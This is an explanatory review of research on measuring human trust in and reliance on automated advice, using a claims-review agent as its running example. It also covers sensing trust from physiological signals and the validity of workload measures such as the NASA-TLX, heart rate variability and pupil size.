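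Some systems do the work themselves instead of giving advice. For these systems, researchers measure either delegation, which means handing over a task one could do oneself, or the share of time people leave the system switched on.

Measuring trust in an alarm system takes two measures, one of how people respond to alarms and one of how much they rely on silence as a sign that all is well. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, explains that false alarms make people respond to alarms slowly or not at all, while missed events make them less willing to rely on silence. A single measure would not show which of these faults had reduced users' trust.

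Eye trackers can measure monitoring, which is how often and how long people look at the system or at the raw data behind its output. Researchers usually take less monitoring as a sign of more trust.

### Following advice and following it rightly

All these measures leave out whether the advice was right. In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that include it, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out case by case:

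- **Relative AI reliance**, or correct switching: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance**, or correct holding: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose two claims reviewers each decide the same 200 files, see the agent's decisions, and then make their final choices. The agent is right on 180. Both reviewers start with the same answers, and neither changes an answer that matches the agent's.

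| Reviewer's first answer | Agent's answer | Files | Reviewer A right in the end | Reviewer B right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 200 | 184 | 168 |

Reviewers A and B have the same agreement and switch fractions, since both switched in 35 of their 55 disagreements with the agent and ended up agreeing with it on 180 files. But A's correct-switching ratio is 80% (32 of 40), compared with 60% for B, and A's correct-holding ratio is 80% (12 of 15), compared with 27% for B. A gets four more files right than the agent would have alone, and B gets twelve fewer.

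B also agrees with the agent 90% of the time, which is how often the agent is right. Patton describes this pattern as "probability matching". A manager could easily mistake it for good calibration, but matching the agent's accuracy rate does not help if the reviewer disagrees on the wrong files.

The ratios leave out the five files on which the reviewer and the agent made the same mistake. An older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, including those five. By that standard A over-relied on 8 of the agent's 20 errors, which corresponds to a catch rate of 60%. The traditional count is better for deciding whether oversight protects customers, because a mistake affects the customer equally whether or not the reviewer would have made it unaided. The ratios better show how the advice affects the reviewer's judgement.

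Correct holding is hard to measure with precision when the agent is good, because there are few cases to count. A's 12 out of 15 is compatible with a true ratio between about 55% and 93%.

An office needs the ratios for both correct switching and correct holding, because a change that makes people more willing to follow advice will tend to raise the first and lower the second. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) seems to show this pattern. Explanations that included examples raised correct switching compared with explanations based on features of the case, and lowered correct holding compared with no explanation. The sizes of these effects are uncertain, with ranges of 0.3–32.9% for the gain and 1.0–24.6% for the loss.

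*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a smaller gain from written explanations. They raised appropriate reliance, meaning following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%). If most of the advice was right, the gain could have come from people becoming more willing to follow any advice, right or wrong.

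### How well stated trust predicts reliance

People who report more trust in a system are only slightly more likely to rely on it. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that had measured both trust and reliance, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. An earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, gives the correlation as 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Trust therefore accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. With a correlation this low, a manager who predicted that the more trusting half of the staff would be the heavier users would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

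The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.27. The highest came from a study of six people, which also produced a correlation of −0.16. Several studies contributed more than one correlation, so there were fewer independent results than correlations. The correlations also compare different people, so they could miss a relationship within each person. For example, a reviewer whose trust rises from 3 to 5 may rely on the agent more than before, even if they still rely on it less than a colleague whose trust is 4.

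Experiments that varied the automation's reliability give some support for a link between trust and reliance, because both rose with reliability. But Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance. An office that improved its agent and then surveyed its staff about trust could therefore overestimate how much their behaviour had changed.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested the link between trust and reliance on automation with 17 aviators at the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Each aviator did four trials of about five minutes, handling four tasks at once: system monitoring, communications, target tracking and resource management. Automation was available for every task and was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others. The aviators could switch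 it on themselves, which the researchers counted as delegation, or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped, which counted as compliance. The researchers measured reliance by how long the automation was on.

The aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general inclination to trust automation before the trials, and the 12-item Jian scale after each one. Neither score predicted reliance (p > .48; the usual threshold is .05), delegation or compliance. The two scores did rise together, with each extra point on the first questionnaire going with about 1.4 extra points on the second.

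The type of task predicted delegation much better. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Compliance was related to workload instead. Workload ratings averaged 20.8 when aviators followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not.

Leaving the automation on for 10% more of the time was associated with a task score about 1.06 points higher, but workload ratings did not fall. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation while it worked. If so, they still had the work of supervising the automation after handing the task over to it.

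Seventeen aviators are too few to show that trust had no effect. Even if a simple correlation between their trust and reliance were zero, the true correlation could be nearly 0.5 in either direction. The behavioural measure was also not very sensitive. The aviators used automation that was 70% reliable about as much as automation that was 90% reliable, although the first failed three times as often. Someone who inferred trust from reliance would have concluded that they trusted both about equally.

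Trust is more closely related to how much people look at an automated task than to how much they follow the automation. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023), a NASA meta-analysis of three experiments, found that people looked at the automated task less often when they had more trust in the automation's performance. Trust in how the automation worked, or in the purpose its designers had given it, showed no such relationship. Patton's review found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and looking, which would explain nearly 10% of the variation.

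People look away from an automated task when they are busy as well as when they trust it. Patton describes one experiment in which people looked at the automated task less as their workload rose, though their trust stayed the same. In another, people looked at it less even as their trust fell. A tired reviewer supervising three agents could easily show the same eye movements as one who trusts them.

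Choosing the interface with the highest trust ratings might let more errors through. Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictured meals, and a simulated AI advised them. Three of the designs were meant to make people think: people had to give their own answer first in one, request the advice in another, and wait 30 seconds for it in the third. People accepted wrong advice less often with these three designs than with designs that showed the advice and an explanation immediately. They also trusted and liked the three designs less.

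### Why people rely on systems they do not trust

People's reliance on a system depends on their confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the system. In an experiment by Patton, people managing a simulated warehouse could choose to use automation, and they used it more when their trust in it was high and their self-confidence was low. If two claims reviewers both rate their trust in an agent at 5 out of 7, but one rates confidence in their own judgement at 6 and the other at 3, the second is likely to follow the agent more often. A trust questionnaire alone would not show why.

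Making the warehouse task harder did not change how much people used the automation, but it did not lower their self-confidence either. Patton then had people look for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In a third experiment, perceived workload affected use. People's use of automation may therefore depend more on how hard a task feels than on how hard the designer meant it to be.

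*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites several studies that link harder tasks to greater over-reliance. If the same happens in a claims office, reviewers will agree with the agent most readily on the files that most need a second opinion, and the agreement fraction for those files will look like trust.

Patton cites a theory by Hoff and Bashir that time limits, the effort of switching a system on and the available alternatives can also change reliance without changing trust. Reliance also depends on the stakes. Raees and Papangelis note that people over-rely less when checking an email to their boss, where a right answer is clearly worth the effort, than when judging the mood of a tweet.

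People may also use a system because the alternative is awkward. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they distrusted AI because of its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more, but faced social barriers to asking them. A new claims reviewer might likewise consult the agent ten times a day to avoid bothering a senior colleague.

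### Attempts to sense trust from the body

*A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines* (Akash, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes an early attempt to detect trust from brain waves (EEG) and skin conductance. People imagined driving a car with an obstacle detector. In each trial the detector reported an obstacle or a clear road, the person chose "trust" or "distrust", and the screen showed whether that choice was correct. The detector was always right in the reliable phase and right half the time in the faulty phase.

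The researchers divided the recordings into one-second windows and, for each of 45 people, trained a computer model to classify the windows as trust or distrust. They labelled every window from the reliable phase "trust" and every window from the faulty phase "distrust", regardless of what the person had chosen. The models therefore learned to recognise which phase a person was in.

In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022) used people's own trust ratings instead. They analysed data from 59 students who played Tetris in a driving simulator while the car drove itself, and who had to take over when prompted. For some students, the car gave no prompt on four of the eight occasions when it should have. The students rated their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds. Their heart, skin and eye data were fed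 to a model that predicted whether a rating would be at least 5, which counted as trust.

In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) played music to 30 people and analysed data from 28 of them. Before each song, one of three recommendation systems predicted whether the listener would like it. The systems were right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time, and listeners rated their trust after every tenth song. The researchers looked for average differences in brain waves and pupil size between the systems, and did not try to classify individual moments as trust or distrust.

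| | What counted as trust | Result | What guessing would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash and colleagues | The detector was in its reliable phase | 71.2% right with the same signals for everyone, 78.6% with signals chosen for each person | 50% by tossing a coin, about 55–60% by always guessing "distrust" |
| Ayoub and colleagues | A rating of 5 or more out of 10 | 81.6% right | 78.3% by always guessing "trust" |
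| Cheung and colleagues | A rating from 1 to 9, compared across systems of different accuracy | Average differences only | No accuracy to compare |

The driving result is much weaker than it looks. Of the 2,229 ratings, 1,745 counted as trust, so a model that always predicted "trust" would have been right almost as often as the actual model. Ayoub and colleagues emphasise the F1-score, which combines the share of trust ratings the model identified with the share of its "trust" predictions that were correct. The model's F1-score was 89.1%, but always predicting "trust" would have scored about 88%. The published figures also imply that the model identified only about 31% of the distrust ratings, which are the ones a warning system would most need to detect.

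Ayoub and colleagues also tested the model on equal numbers of trust and distrust ratings, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 74.8% of the time and identified about 70% of the distrust ratings, so the signals contain some information about how people will rate their trust. But the researchers do not report testing the model on drivers left out of its training data, so it may partly have learned to recognise individual drivers.

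The study by Akash and colleagues has a similar weakness. Neighbouring windows overlapped by half, and the researchers divided them at random between training and testing, so a model could be tested on data it had partly seen in training. Each person also went through one phase before the other. Half the participants did the phases in the opposite order, but this does not remove the effect of order from a model trained and tested on one person, which could succeed by detecting that the person had become more tired or more used to the headset.

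### Trust or surprise

In all three studies, researchers lowered trust by making the system fail. Failures also surprise people, make them uncertain and give them more to think about, and each of these can change the same bodily signals.

The music study offers the best chance to separate trust from uncertainty. Listeners trusted the system that was 80% accurate most, the 50% system less and the 20% system least. Theta waves at the front of the head were strongest for the 50% system, followed by the 20% system and then the 80% system. If theta tracked trust, the 50% system should have fallen in the middle, so this order fits uncertainty better. Uncertainty should be highest with the 50% system because its predictions carry no information, whereas listeners can learn to expect the opposite of what the 20% system predicts. The difference in theta between the 50% and 20% systems was not statistically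 significant, so the order is only suggestive.

Pupil size also suggested surprise. With the 80% system, listeners' pupils were wider when a song they liked followed a prediction that they would dislike it. With the 20% system, the difference was reversed. Cheung and colleagues explain that listeners had learned to expect the opposite of what that system predicted, so a disliked song surprised them after the same prediction.

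Surprise is still some evidence of trust, since an error surprises only people who expected the system to be right. But it comes after the error, and a supervisor would want to know beforehand that a reviewer was trusting the agent too much. Akash and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using only signals recorded between the detector's report and the person's choice, before the person learned whether the report was right. But people had a harder choice to make in the faulty phase, and their signals may reflect that difficulty.

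In the driving study, higher trust went with higher skin conductance, whereas an earlier study had found lower skin conductance when people had high trust and little to think about. Ayoub and colleagues suggest that drivers who trusted the car may have had higher skin conductance because they were more excited by the Tetris game in the car. Ranes and colleagues left bodily measures out of their analysis of trust because they considered them closer to stress than to trust.

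A better test would vary trust without having the agent make errors. Researchers could tell half the participants that an agent had an excellent record and the other half that it had a poor one, then give both groups the same correct advice. If signals separated people who reported high trust from those who reported low trust, surprise at errors could not be the reason. Stress might still explain the difference, so the researchers would also have to ask how tense people felt.

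A trust sensor could do harm even if it worked fairly well. Akash and colleagues' models often misclassified trust as distrust. The researchers argue that this would probably not matter, because a machine that responded to the reading would act to increase trust. But if a reviewer already accepts too many wrong decisions, increasing their trust could lead them to accept even more.

### Whether to measure trust at all

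Some researchers would focus on behaviour. Raees and Papangelis argue that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people can tell good advice from bad, and that studies should measure this directly. Ranes and colleagues also favour behavioural measures that take account of the task. The weak correlations support this view. If the office wants to know whether its reviewers correct the agent's errors, asking how much they trust the agent is an indirect way to find out.

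The case for keeping the concept of trust is that behaviour depends heavily on the situation. Ayoub and colleagues point out that reliance in one task often generalises poorly to others. A reviewer who accepts everything under time pressure may check everything when the pressure is gone, and their opinion of the agent may help to predict this. Before an office introduces an agent, there is no behaviour to measure. When its use is compulsory, behaviour reveals little about what people would do given a choice.

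There is some evidence that attitudes predict behaviour if the question is specific enough. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people made a decision, talked to a conversational AI, and could then change their minds. Trust in the AI's competence predicted how far they followed it, but the other kinds of trust did not. The effect was modest, at 0.21 on a standardised scale, and only just reached statistical significance (p = .04). The three-item trust scale also predicts intentions, but *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) warns that neither a high nor a low trust score is proof of good judgement. A real test of the argument would require following the same people from one job to another, which none of these studies did.

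An office can reasonably use behaviour to judge whether oversight works and trust ratings to look for the reasons. If correct holding falls while trust stays the same, the cause may be a longer queue or harder files. If trust rises as correct holding falls, reviewers may have become complacent.

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object to treating AI-assisted decisions mainly as a matter of calibrating trust. They want people and AI systems to work out together what a decision involves. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the path as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool was right about the distance, so the hiker's trust was well placed by the usual standard. But it never came up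 whether the shortest path was the right thing to look for, or whether the hiker should have waited or turned back.

Benk and Sokol argue that calibration makes sense when the options, the goal and the right answer are all settled. Many real decisions don't meet these conditions. The advice may even change what the person wants, and so change the standard for judging the advice. In a small example from the music study, listeners rated songs they had previously liked about 0.8 points lower on the nine-point scale when a system predicted they would dislike them.

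Benk and Sokol do not claim that trust is irrelevant, and they acknowledge two difficulties with their position. First, people find it hard to call a decision good when it ends in a head injury, however sensible the reasoning was. Second, other researchers believe that a more exact theory of reliance would solve the problem, though Benk and Sokol reply that such theories also assume a settled goal and known options. Their argument is conceptual, and they offer no tested measure to replace calibration.

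The objection also limits the two appropriate-reliance ratios, because calculating them requires knowing which answers were right. Raees and Papangelis note that most such measures come from tasks with a fixed answer and that AI-written text often has none. A claims office can usually establish whether a policy covers a broken window, but it can't judge the tone of a letter to a grieving customer in the same way. A reviewer who rewrites the agent's draft of that letter may be neither correcting an error nor overruling a correct output.

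## Testing whether a measure can be believed

An office that has collected override counts, workload ratings and heart readings still has to find out how far to trust each one, which it can do by testing for five properties. A good measure responds when someone deliberately changes the demand on overseers, and gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. It also agrees with other measures of the same thing, is unaffected by unrelated changes, and predicts errors.

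### Responding to a change in demand

To run this test, the office deliberately makes the work harder, for example by hiding the policy clause for half of the files, and checks whether the measure changes. Aviation researchers often use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a set of simple cockpit tasks that get harder when events occur more often. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* collected results from 19 articles. Scores on the NASA-TLX questionnaire averaged 25.3 for the easy versions and 62.8 for the hard ones, and the gap was always at least 20 points.

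The TLX easily detects a difference in demand this large. But scores for the easy versions ranged from 10 to 56, and scores for the hard ones from 45 to 77. A score of 50 could therefore come from an easy task in one study and a hard task in another, so it means little without a comparison. Two claims agents may also differ much less in demand than these tasks did. The office should test its measure with a change about as small as the one it hopes to detect.

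A test of a measure should also use more than two levels of difficulty. *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics* describes an experiment with the video game Pong in which players' pupils first widened and then narrowed as the game got harder, while their scores fell throughout. An experimenter who compared only the easiest and hardest levels might have concluded that pupils do not respond to difficulty.

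### Repeatability and the smallest detectable change

Suppose the claims reviewers' TLX scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, which means that about two thirds of them lie within 15 points of the average. A week later the reviewers rate a similar batch, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8. About 80% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) then comes from lasting differences between reviewers, and 20% is noise. The typical error in a single score is:

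measurement error = spread × √(1 − repeat correlation) = 15 × √0.2 = 6.7 points

A change is the difference between two scores, and both contain this error. The error in the change is therefore √2 × 6.7, or 9.5 points. Noise alone stays within 1.96 times that figure 95% of the time:

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × 9.5 = 18.6 points

One reviewer's score must therefore move by about 19 points before a manager can be reasonably sure that anything has changed. The manager cannot tell whether a rise from 50 to 62 is a real change, because noise alone would move the score by at least 12 points, up or down, about one time in five.

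A manager can use team averages sooner, because one reviewer's error partly cancels another's. The smallest detectable change shrinks with the square root of the number of people:

| Number of reviewers | Smallest detectable change in their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6 points |
| 4 | 9.3 points |
| 9 | 6.2 points |
| 25 | 3.7 points |

Averaging also lowers the threshold for a single reviewer, from 18.6 to 9.3 points if the reviewer gives four ratings before a change and four after it.

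These figures assume that the errors are independent. If the heating fails on the day of the second rating, every score may rise together, and adding reviewers will not cancel the error. The figures also describe only the reviewers who took part. If the new agent's effect varies from person to person, the office needs a wider margin to predict its effect on other staff.

A repeat correlation can mislead in two ways. If every reviewer scores exactly 10 points lower the second time, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though no score was repeated. The correlation also depends on how much the reviewers' scores differ. With the same measurement error of 6.7 points, it would be 0.55 instead of 0.8 if their spread were only 10 points. An office that takes a repeatability figure from another study should therefore use the measurement error in points rather than the correlation.

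It is also hard to ensure that nothing relevant has changed between the two readings. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), pilots who supervised drones rated their workload lower each time they repeated a routine task. Objective estimates showed a similar pattern, so practice had probably made the work easier. Treating the whole drop as measurement error would have made the ratings look less repeatable than they were.

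### Agreement between measures

If two instruments both measure workload, people with high readings on one should tend to have high readings on the other. *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 150 people who operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. In four scenarios, they watched for threats, changes, or both at once. The researchers recorded brain waves, heartbeats, blood flow and oxygen in the brain, and eye movements, and asked people how heavy the workload was.

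The individual measures were repeatable, and several responded to the differences between scenarios. For example, the time people's eyes rested on one spot distinguished one task from two. Other measures separated the two single tasks but were worse at showing when people had to do both. The researchers found no general workload factor, a common component that would make all of a person's readings high or low together. They found a partial exception when they analysed how much each person's readings changed between low and high workload. Heart rate variability and oxygen at the front of the brain then appeared to share a component, which they interpreted as effort.

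Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, describe the ratings and the readings from the five kinds of sensor in the 2015 study as largely independent of one another. The same team as in the 2015 study had already reported a similar pattern in *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues, 2014), where they found several factors, each tied to a single bodily system.

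Other researchers have since published correlations for particular pairs of measures. *Cognitive workload across subjective and electrodermal measures in relation to previous-night sleep* compared TLX scores with the change in skin conductance during a task, and *Measuring and reducing surgical staff stress in a realistic operating room setting* made a similar comparison. *Dose-dependent cardiac autonomic dysregulation under classroom crowding* compared the TLX with heart rate variability at three levels of crowding and summarised earlier results for the same pair. *Cognitive ergonomics* (Fogelberg, Cao and Thorvald, 2025) took four measures while 33 people assembled a 3D-printed drone.

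| Source | Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies, according to *Dose-dependent cardiac autonomic dysregulation under classroom crowding* | TLX and heart rate variability | Often 0.10 to 0.30 in strength |
| The classroom study's own data | TLX and heart rate variability | 0.64 to 0.79 in strength |
| *Cognitive workload across subjective and electrodermal measures in relation to previous-night sleep* | TLX and skin conductance | 0.13 |
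| *Measuring and reducing surgical staff stress in a realistic operating room setting* | Workload ratings and skin conductance | −0.06 to 0.35 |
| Fogelberg and colleagues | Effort rating and heart rate variability | 0.01 |
| Fogelberg and colleagues | Effort rating and completion time | 0.70 |
| Fogelberg and colleagues | Effort rating and errors | 0.51 |

None of the skin conductance correlations was statistically significant. The strong correlations in the table are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because both studies pooled people from contrasting conditions. If crowding raises everyone's workload ratings and lowers everyone's heart rate variability, the pooled data will show a strong correlation even if the people with the highest ratings in any one room are not those with the lowest variability. The classroom paper attributes much of its result to this effect.

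Something similar probably happened with the drones. People who had learned the assembly in virtual reality averaged 8 minutes 18 seconds and six errors, while those who had learned from a video or a robot averaged under 4 minutes and at most one error. The virtual reality group also gave the highest effort ratings, so part of the 0.70 reflects a difference between groups. The near-zero result for heart rate variability isn't conclusive either, because only 27 people had usable heart data and most participants finished in under 4 minutes.

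Pooling also explains how several measures can respond to demand and still barely correlate across people. When the claims office changes agents, its reviewers' average workload rating and average heart rate may both rise. But the reviewer whose rating rises most may have only an ordinary rise in heart rate. Either measure would show that the new agent is harder to oversee on average, but the two would identify different people as overloaded. Matthews and colleagues advise particular caution when using several measures to judge an individual operator.

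Measures that don't rely on bodily signals can also disagree. *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation* (2025), a paper about evaluating charts and other visualisations, found weak and inconsistent correlations between people's ratings of their own workload, their response times and their accuracy. It also found limited agreement between those ratings and workload estimates from brain waves.

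### Why the measures disagree

The simplest explanation is **noise**. Random error weakens any correlation, by an amount that depends on how repeatable the two measures are:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(repeatability of one × repeatability of the other)

If two measures tracked exactly the same thing and each had a repeat correlation of 0.8, random noise would lower the correlation between them to 0.8. For noise to lower it to 0.2, each measure would need a repeat correlation of about 0.2. Matthews and colleagues found that their measures were repeatable, so random noise cannot account for most of the disagreement between the measures.

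Stable differences between people that have nothing to do with load might account for more of it. A person's resting heart rate is repeatable partly because it depends on fitness. Some people may also rate even trivial tasks as demanding. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock note that researchers usually correct bodily readings for each person's baseline but rarely do the same for ratings. They also cite studies that found better agreement when researchers tracked changes within each person.

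Another possibility is that there are **several kinds of workload**. Searching a screen, remembering a rule and coping with time pressure may draw on different systems in the brain, and each measure may respond to only some of them. This would explain why bodily responses differ from task to task. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock describe four simulation studies in which harder work always raised people's workload ratings and changed at least one bodily measure, but not the same ones each time. In some cases harder work raised heart rate variability, which usually falls under load. But the factors found in 2014 each matched a single bodily system, so they may reflect differences between the instruments more than between kinds of mental work.

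The third explanation is that workload is not a single thing. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock note that the two most cited works on the subject define it differently, one as the burden on a person of reaching a level of performance and the other as a relation between the mental resources a task requires and those available. On this view, researchers gave a name to a loose collection of experiences, bodily responses and results, then assumed the name referred to something real. A workload questionnaire can still be useful if it predicts something that matters, such as mistakes. A quality-of-life survey, for example, can predict the risk of suicide even though it mixes questions about health, friends and work.

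The evidence does not settle whether there are several kinds of workload or whether the word refers to no single thing. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock accept that better instruments may reveal a common factor, but they doubt that even reports from expert self-observers and perfect brain recordings would agree closely enough to be interchangeable, because people construct their sense of workload rather than reading it directly from their brains. Either way, an office should not assume that a cheap measure can replace an expensive one until it has compared the two on its own staff.

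### Staying still when something else changes

To run this test, the office keeps the files the same and changes something that should not matter. It might raise the room temperature, brighten the screens or ask reviewers to work standing up. If a heart or pupil reading changes as much as it does between easy and hard files, the office cannot treat that reading as a measure of mental load without controlling or recording those conditions. Counts need the same test. If the number of overrides doubles when a designer moves the "refuse" button to a more prominent place, the count depends on more than the agent's decisions.

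Measures that are stable in a laboratory may be less stable at work. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (2025) cites research in which heart rate varied by up to 50% in the field but by no more than 10% in the laboratory. Variation that large could easily hide a modest effect of mental effort.

The review also describes a scheme, based on 28 industrial workers, that classes a heart rate of 70 to 100 beats a minute as low workload and 100 to 125 as moderate. The scheme covers physical and mental work together, so a seated claims reviewer with a heart rate of 80 could be at the limit of what they can keep in mind, and the scheme would still class their workload as low.

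### Predicting errors

A measure that doesn't agree with others may still be useful if it predicts mistakes. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock list correlations between TLX scores and performance from ten comparisons, all on tasks that demand attention. People who reported a higher workload performed significantly worse in only four of them. The strongest of those four correlations was −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in performance. In a 12-minute monitoring task with 342 people, the correlation was −0.01.

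Single questions from the TLX did better in some cases. In seven of the ten comparisons, people who rated their own performance as poor had performed significantly worse, with correlations as strong as −0.50. In three monitoring tasks, people who reported more effort performed better, so a manager who treated high effort as a warning sign would have flagged the better performers.

These correlations show which people did worse over a whole task, but not whether a measure can predict when someone is about to miss an error. The claims office could test that with seeded errors, by comparing readings taken just before the errors a reviewer caught with readings taken just before those the same reviewer missed. The readings have to precede the errors because finding an error can itself raise the heart rate or change how hard the work feels.

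### When load and performance move apart

Researchers call it "dissociation" when measures that should move together diverge. In one common form, performance holds steady while effort rises. Suppose a new version of the claims agent writes longer and vaguer explanations. Reviewers may keep their catch rate at 80% by concentrating harder and skipping breaks. The catch rate will then show no problem until they can no longer sustain the extra effort, whereas a workload rating might show it in the first week.

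*Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?* (Yeh and Wickens, 1984) reports three experiments in which conditions that led people to invest more mental resources improved performance but also raised workload ratings. The two do not always rise together. The bonus in the gauge-monitoring experiment by Pütz and colleagues made people respond faster, yet the task felt less effortful.

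Yeh and Wickens also found that the number of tasks people do at once affects their workload ratings more than their performance, whereas competition between tasks for the same resources affects performance more. For example, a reviewer might read a policy while listening to a customer, or while sorting envelopes by colour. The reviewer might rate these as about equally demanding because both involve two tasks. But reading and listening both require language, so the reviewer would probably make more mistakes while listening to the customer.

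Reported load can fall as the work becomes riskier. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock describe a driving simulator study in which people drove considerably faster when the lanes were wider but rated their effort as lower. Reviewers who start to skim an agent's decisions can show the same pattern. The drone pilots in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* also rated their workload lower in the high-demand trial than in the low-demand ones, although objective estimates differed little. They had done a low-demand trial first, so practice may explain the lower ratings.

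A rating is therefore easier to interpret alongside the catch rate:

| | Catch rate holds | Catch rate falls |
|---|---|---|
| Reported load rises | People are probably compensating with extra effort | People are probably overloaded |
| Reported load falls | The work has probably become easier | People are probably checking less |

### Testing a model on new people

Models that estimate load from bodily signals also need to be tested on people whose data was not used in training. If researchers divide their recordings at random between training and testing, a model may learn to recognise individual people, as the trust model by Ayoub and colleagues may have done. Suppose one claims reviewer has a resting heart rate of 58 and worked mostly on hard files during the recording. The model may learn to associate a rate near 58 with high load. It will then do well on that reviewer's remaining data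 but overestimate the load on a new colleague who has the same heart rate and an easy job.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a worked example using 600 segments resembling brain-wave recordings, 20 from each of 30 people. When the same people appeared in training and testing, the model made 18 errors and was right 97.0% of the time. When it was tested only on people it had never seen, it made 174 errors and was right 71.0% of the time. Accuracy for individual people ranged from 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. This is an extreme case, because every segment from one person had the same correct answer, so the model could get it right by recognising someone from training.

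The gap also appears in real work. *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress* tested models on pilots during flight training. Scores were 0.22 higher on average when the models had trained on data from the same pilot. Even so, a model fitted to one pilot may not work well on that pilot's next flight. Performance fell sharply when the test used a whole flight left out of training, partly because there were only four flights per pilot to learn from.

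Cutting recordings into overlapping windows can add to the problem. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Workload Classification*, shorter, overlapping windows raised average accuracy from 0.324 to 0.380 on a mental arithmetic task. Most of the gain came from tests on people whose data the model had already seen.

How much a random split between training and test data inflates accuracy depends on the data. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), which compares models for reading blood oxygen in the brain, checked whether models trained on one person's data scored higher when the test data were recorded close in time to the training data. Separating the two in time lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and most of the drop came from four tasks. The inflation can therefore be small, but readers cannot tell how large it is in a given study unless the researchers also report a stricter test.

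The right test depends on how the office will use the model. If it plans to collect calibration data from every reviewer, it should test the model on data from the same reviewers on later days. If it wants the model to work as soon as someone puts on the sensor, it must test on people whose data was not used in training.

### An Army experiment that used many measures at once

Adaptive automation takes over some of a person's tasks when their workload seems too high and hands them back when it seems too low. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested two features of such a system with 24 US Army aviators. They thought it was not yet feasible to control the automation with noisy bodily signals, so they used a computer model to estimate workload from the tasks in progress.

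The aviators handled system monitoring, communications, target tracking and fuel management at the same time. Each did four ten-minute sessions, one for every combination of two displays and two kinds of handoff. The transparent display added a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching automation on and off, while the opaque display had only the switches. In voluntary handoffs the system suggested a change and the aviator decided whether to accept it, and in forced handoffs the system made the change itself.

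The researchers measured workload, trust and situation awareness. These are the significant differences they found for individual measures:

| Measure | Between displays | Between handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Task scores | Multitasking and system monitoring | Communications |
| TLX, and a workload rating every 30 seconds | None | None |
| Heart rate variability and pupil size | None | None |
| Awareness questions while the screen was frozen | Comprehension and anticipation | Comprehension and perception |
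| Aviators' ratings of their own awareness | None | None |
| Time spent looking at automated tasks | None | Fuel management |
| Trust questionnaire | None | None |

Neither the questionnaires nor the bodily signals showed a clear difference in workload between the displays. TLX scores averaged 61.4 with the opaque display and 61.0 with the transparent one. Vogl and colleagues still conclude that transparent displays increased workload, because they analysed ratings, bodily signals and task scores together, and the multitasking and monitoring scores differed strongly.

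The direction of that difference is in doubt because the published averages contradict the written conclusions. On average, aviators did better on both scores with the transparent display, at about 0.80 with it and 0.63 without it for multitasking, and about 67 and 65 for monitoring. In 97% of cases, a computer model could identify which display an aviator had used, even for aviators left out of its training. This shows that the displays affected the measurements, but not that they affected workload.

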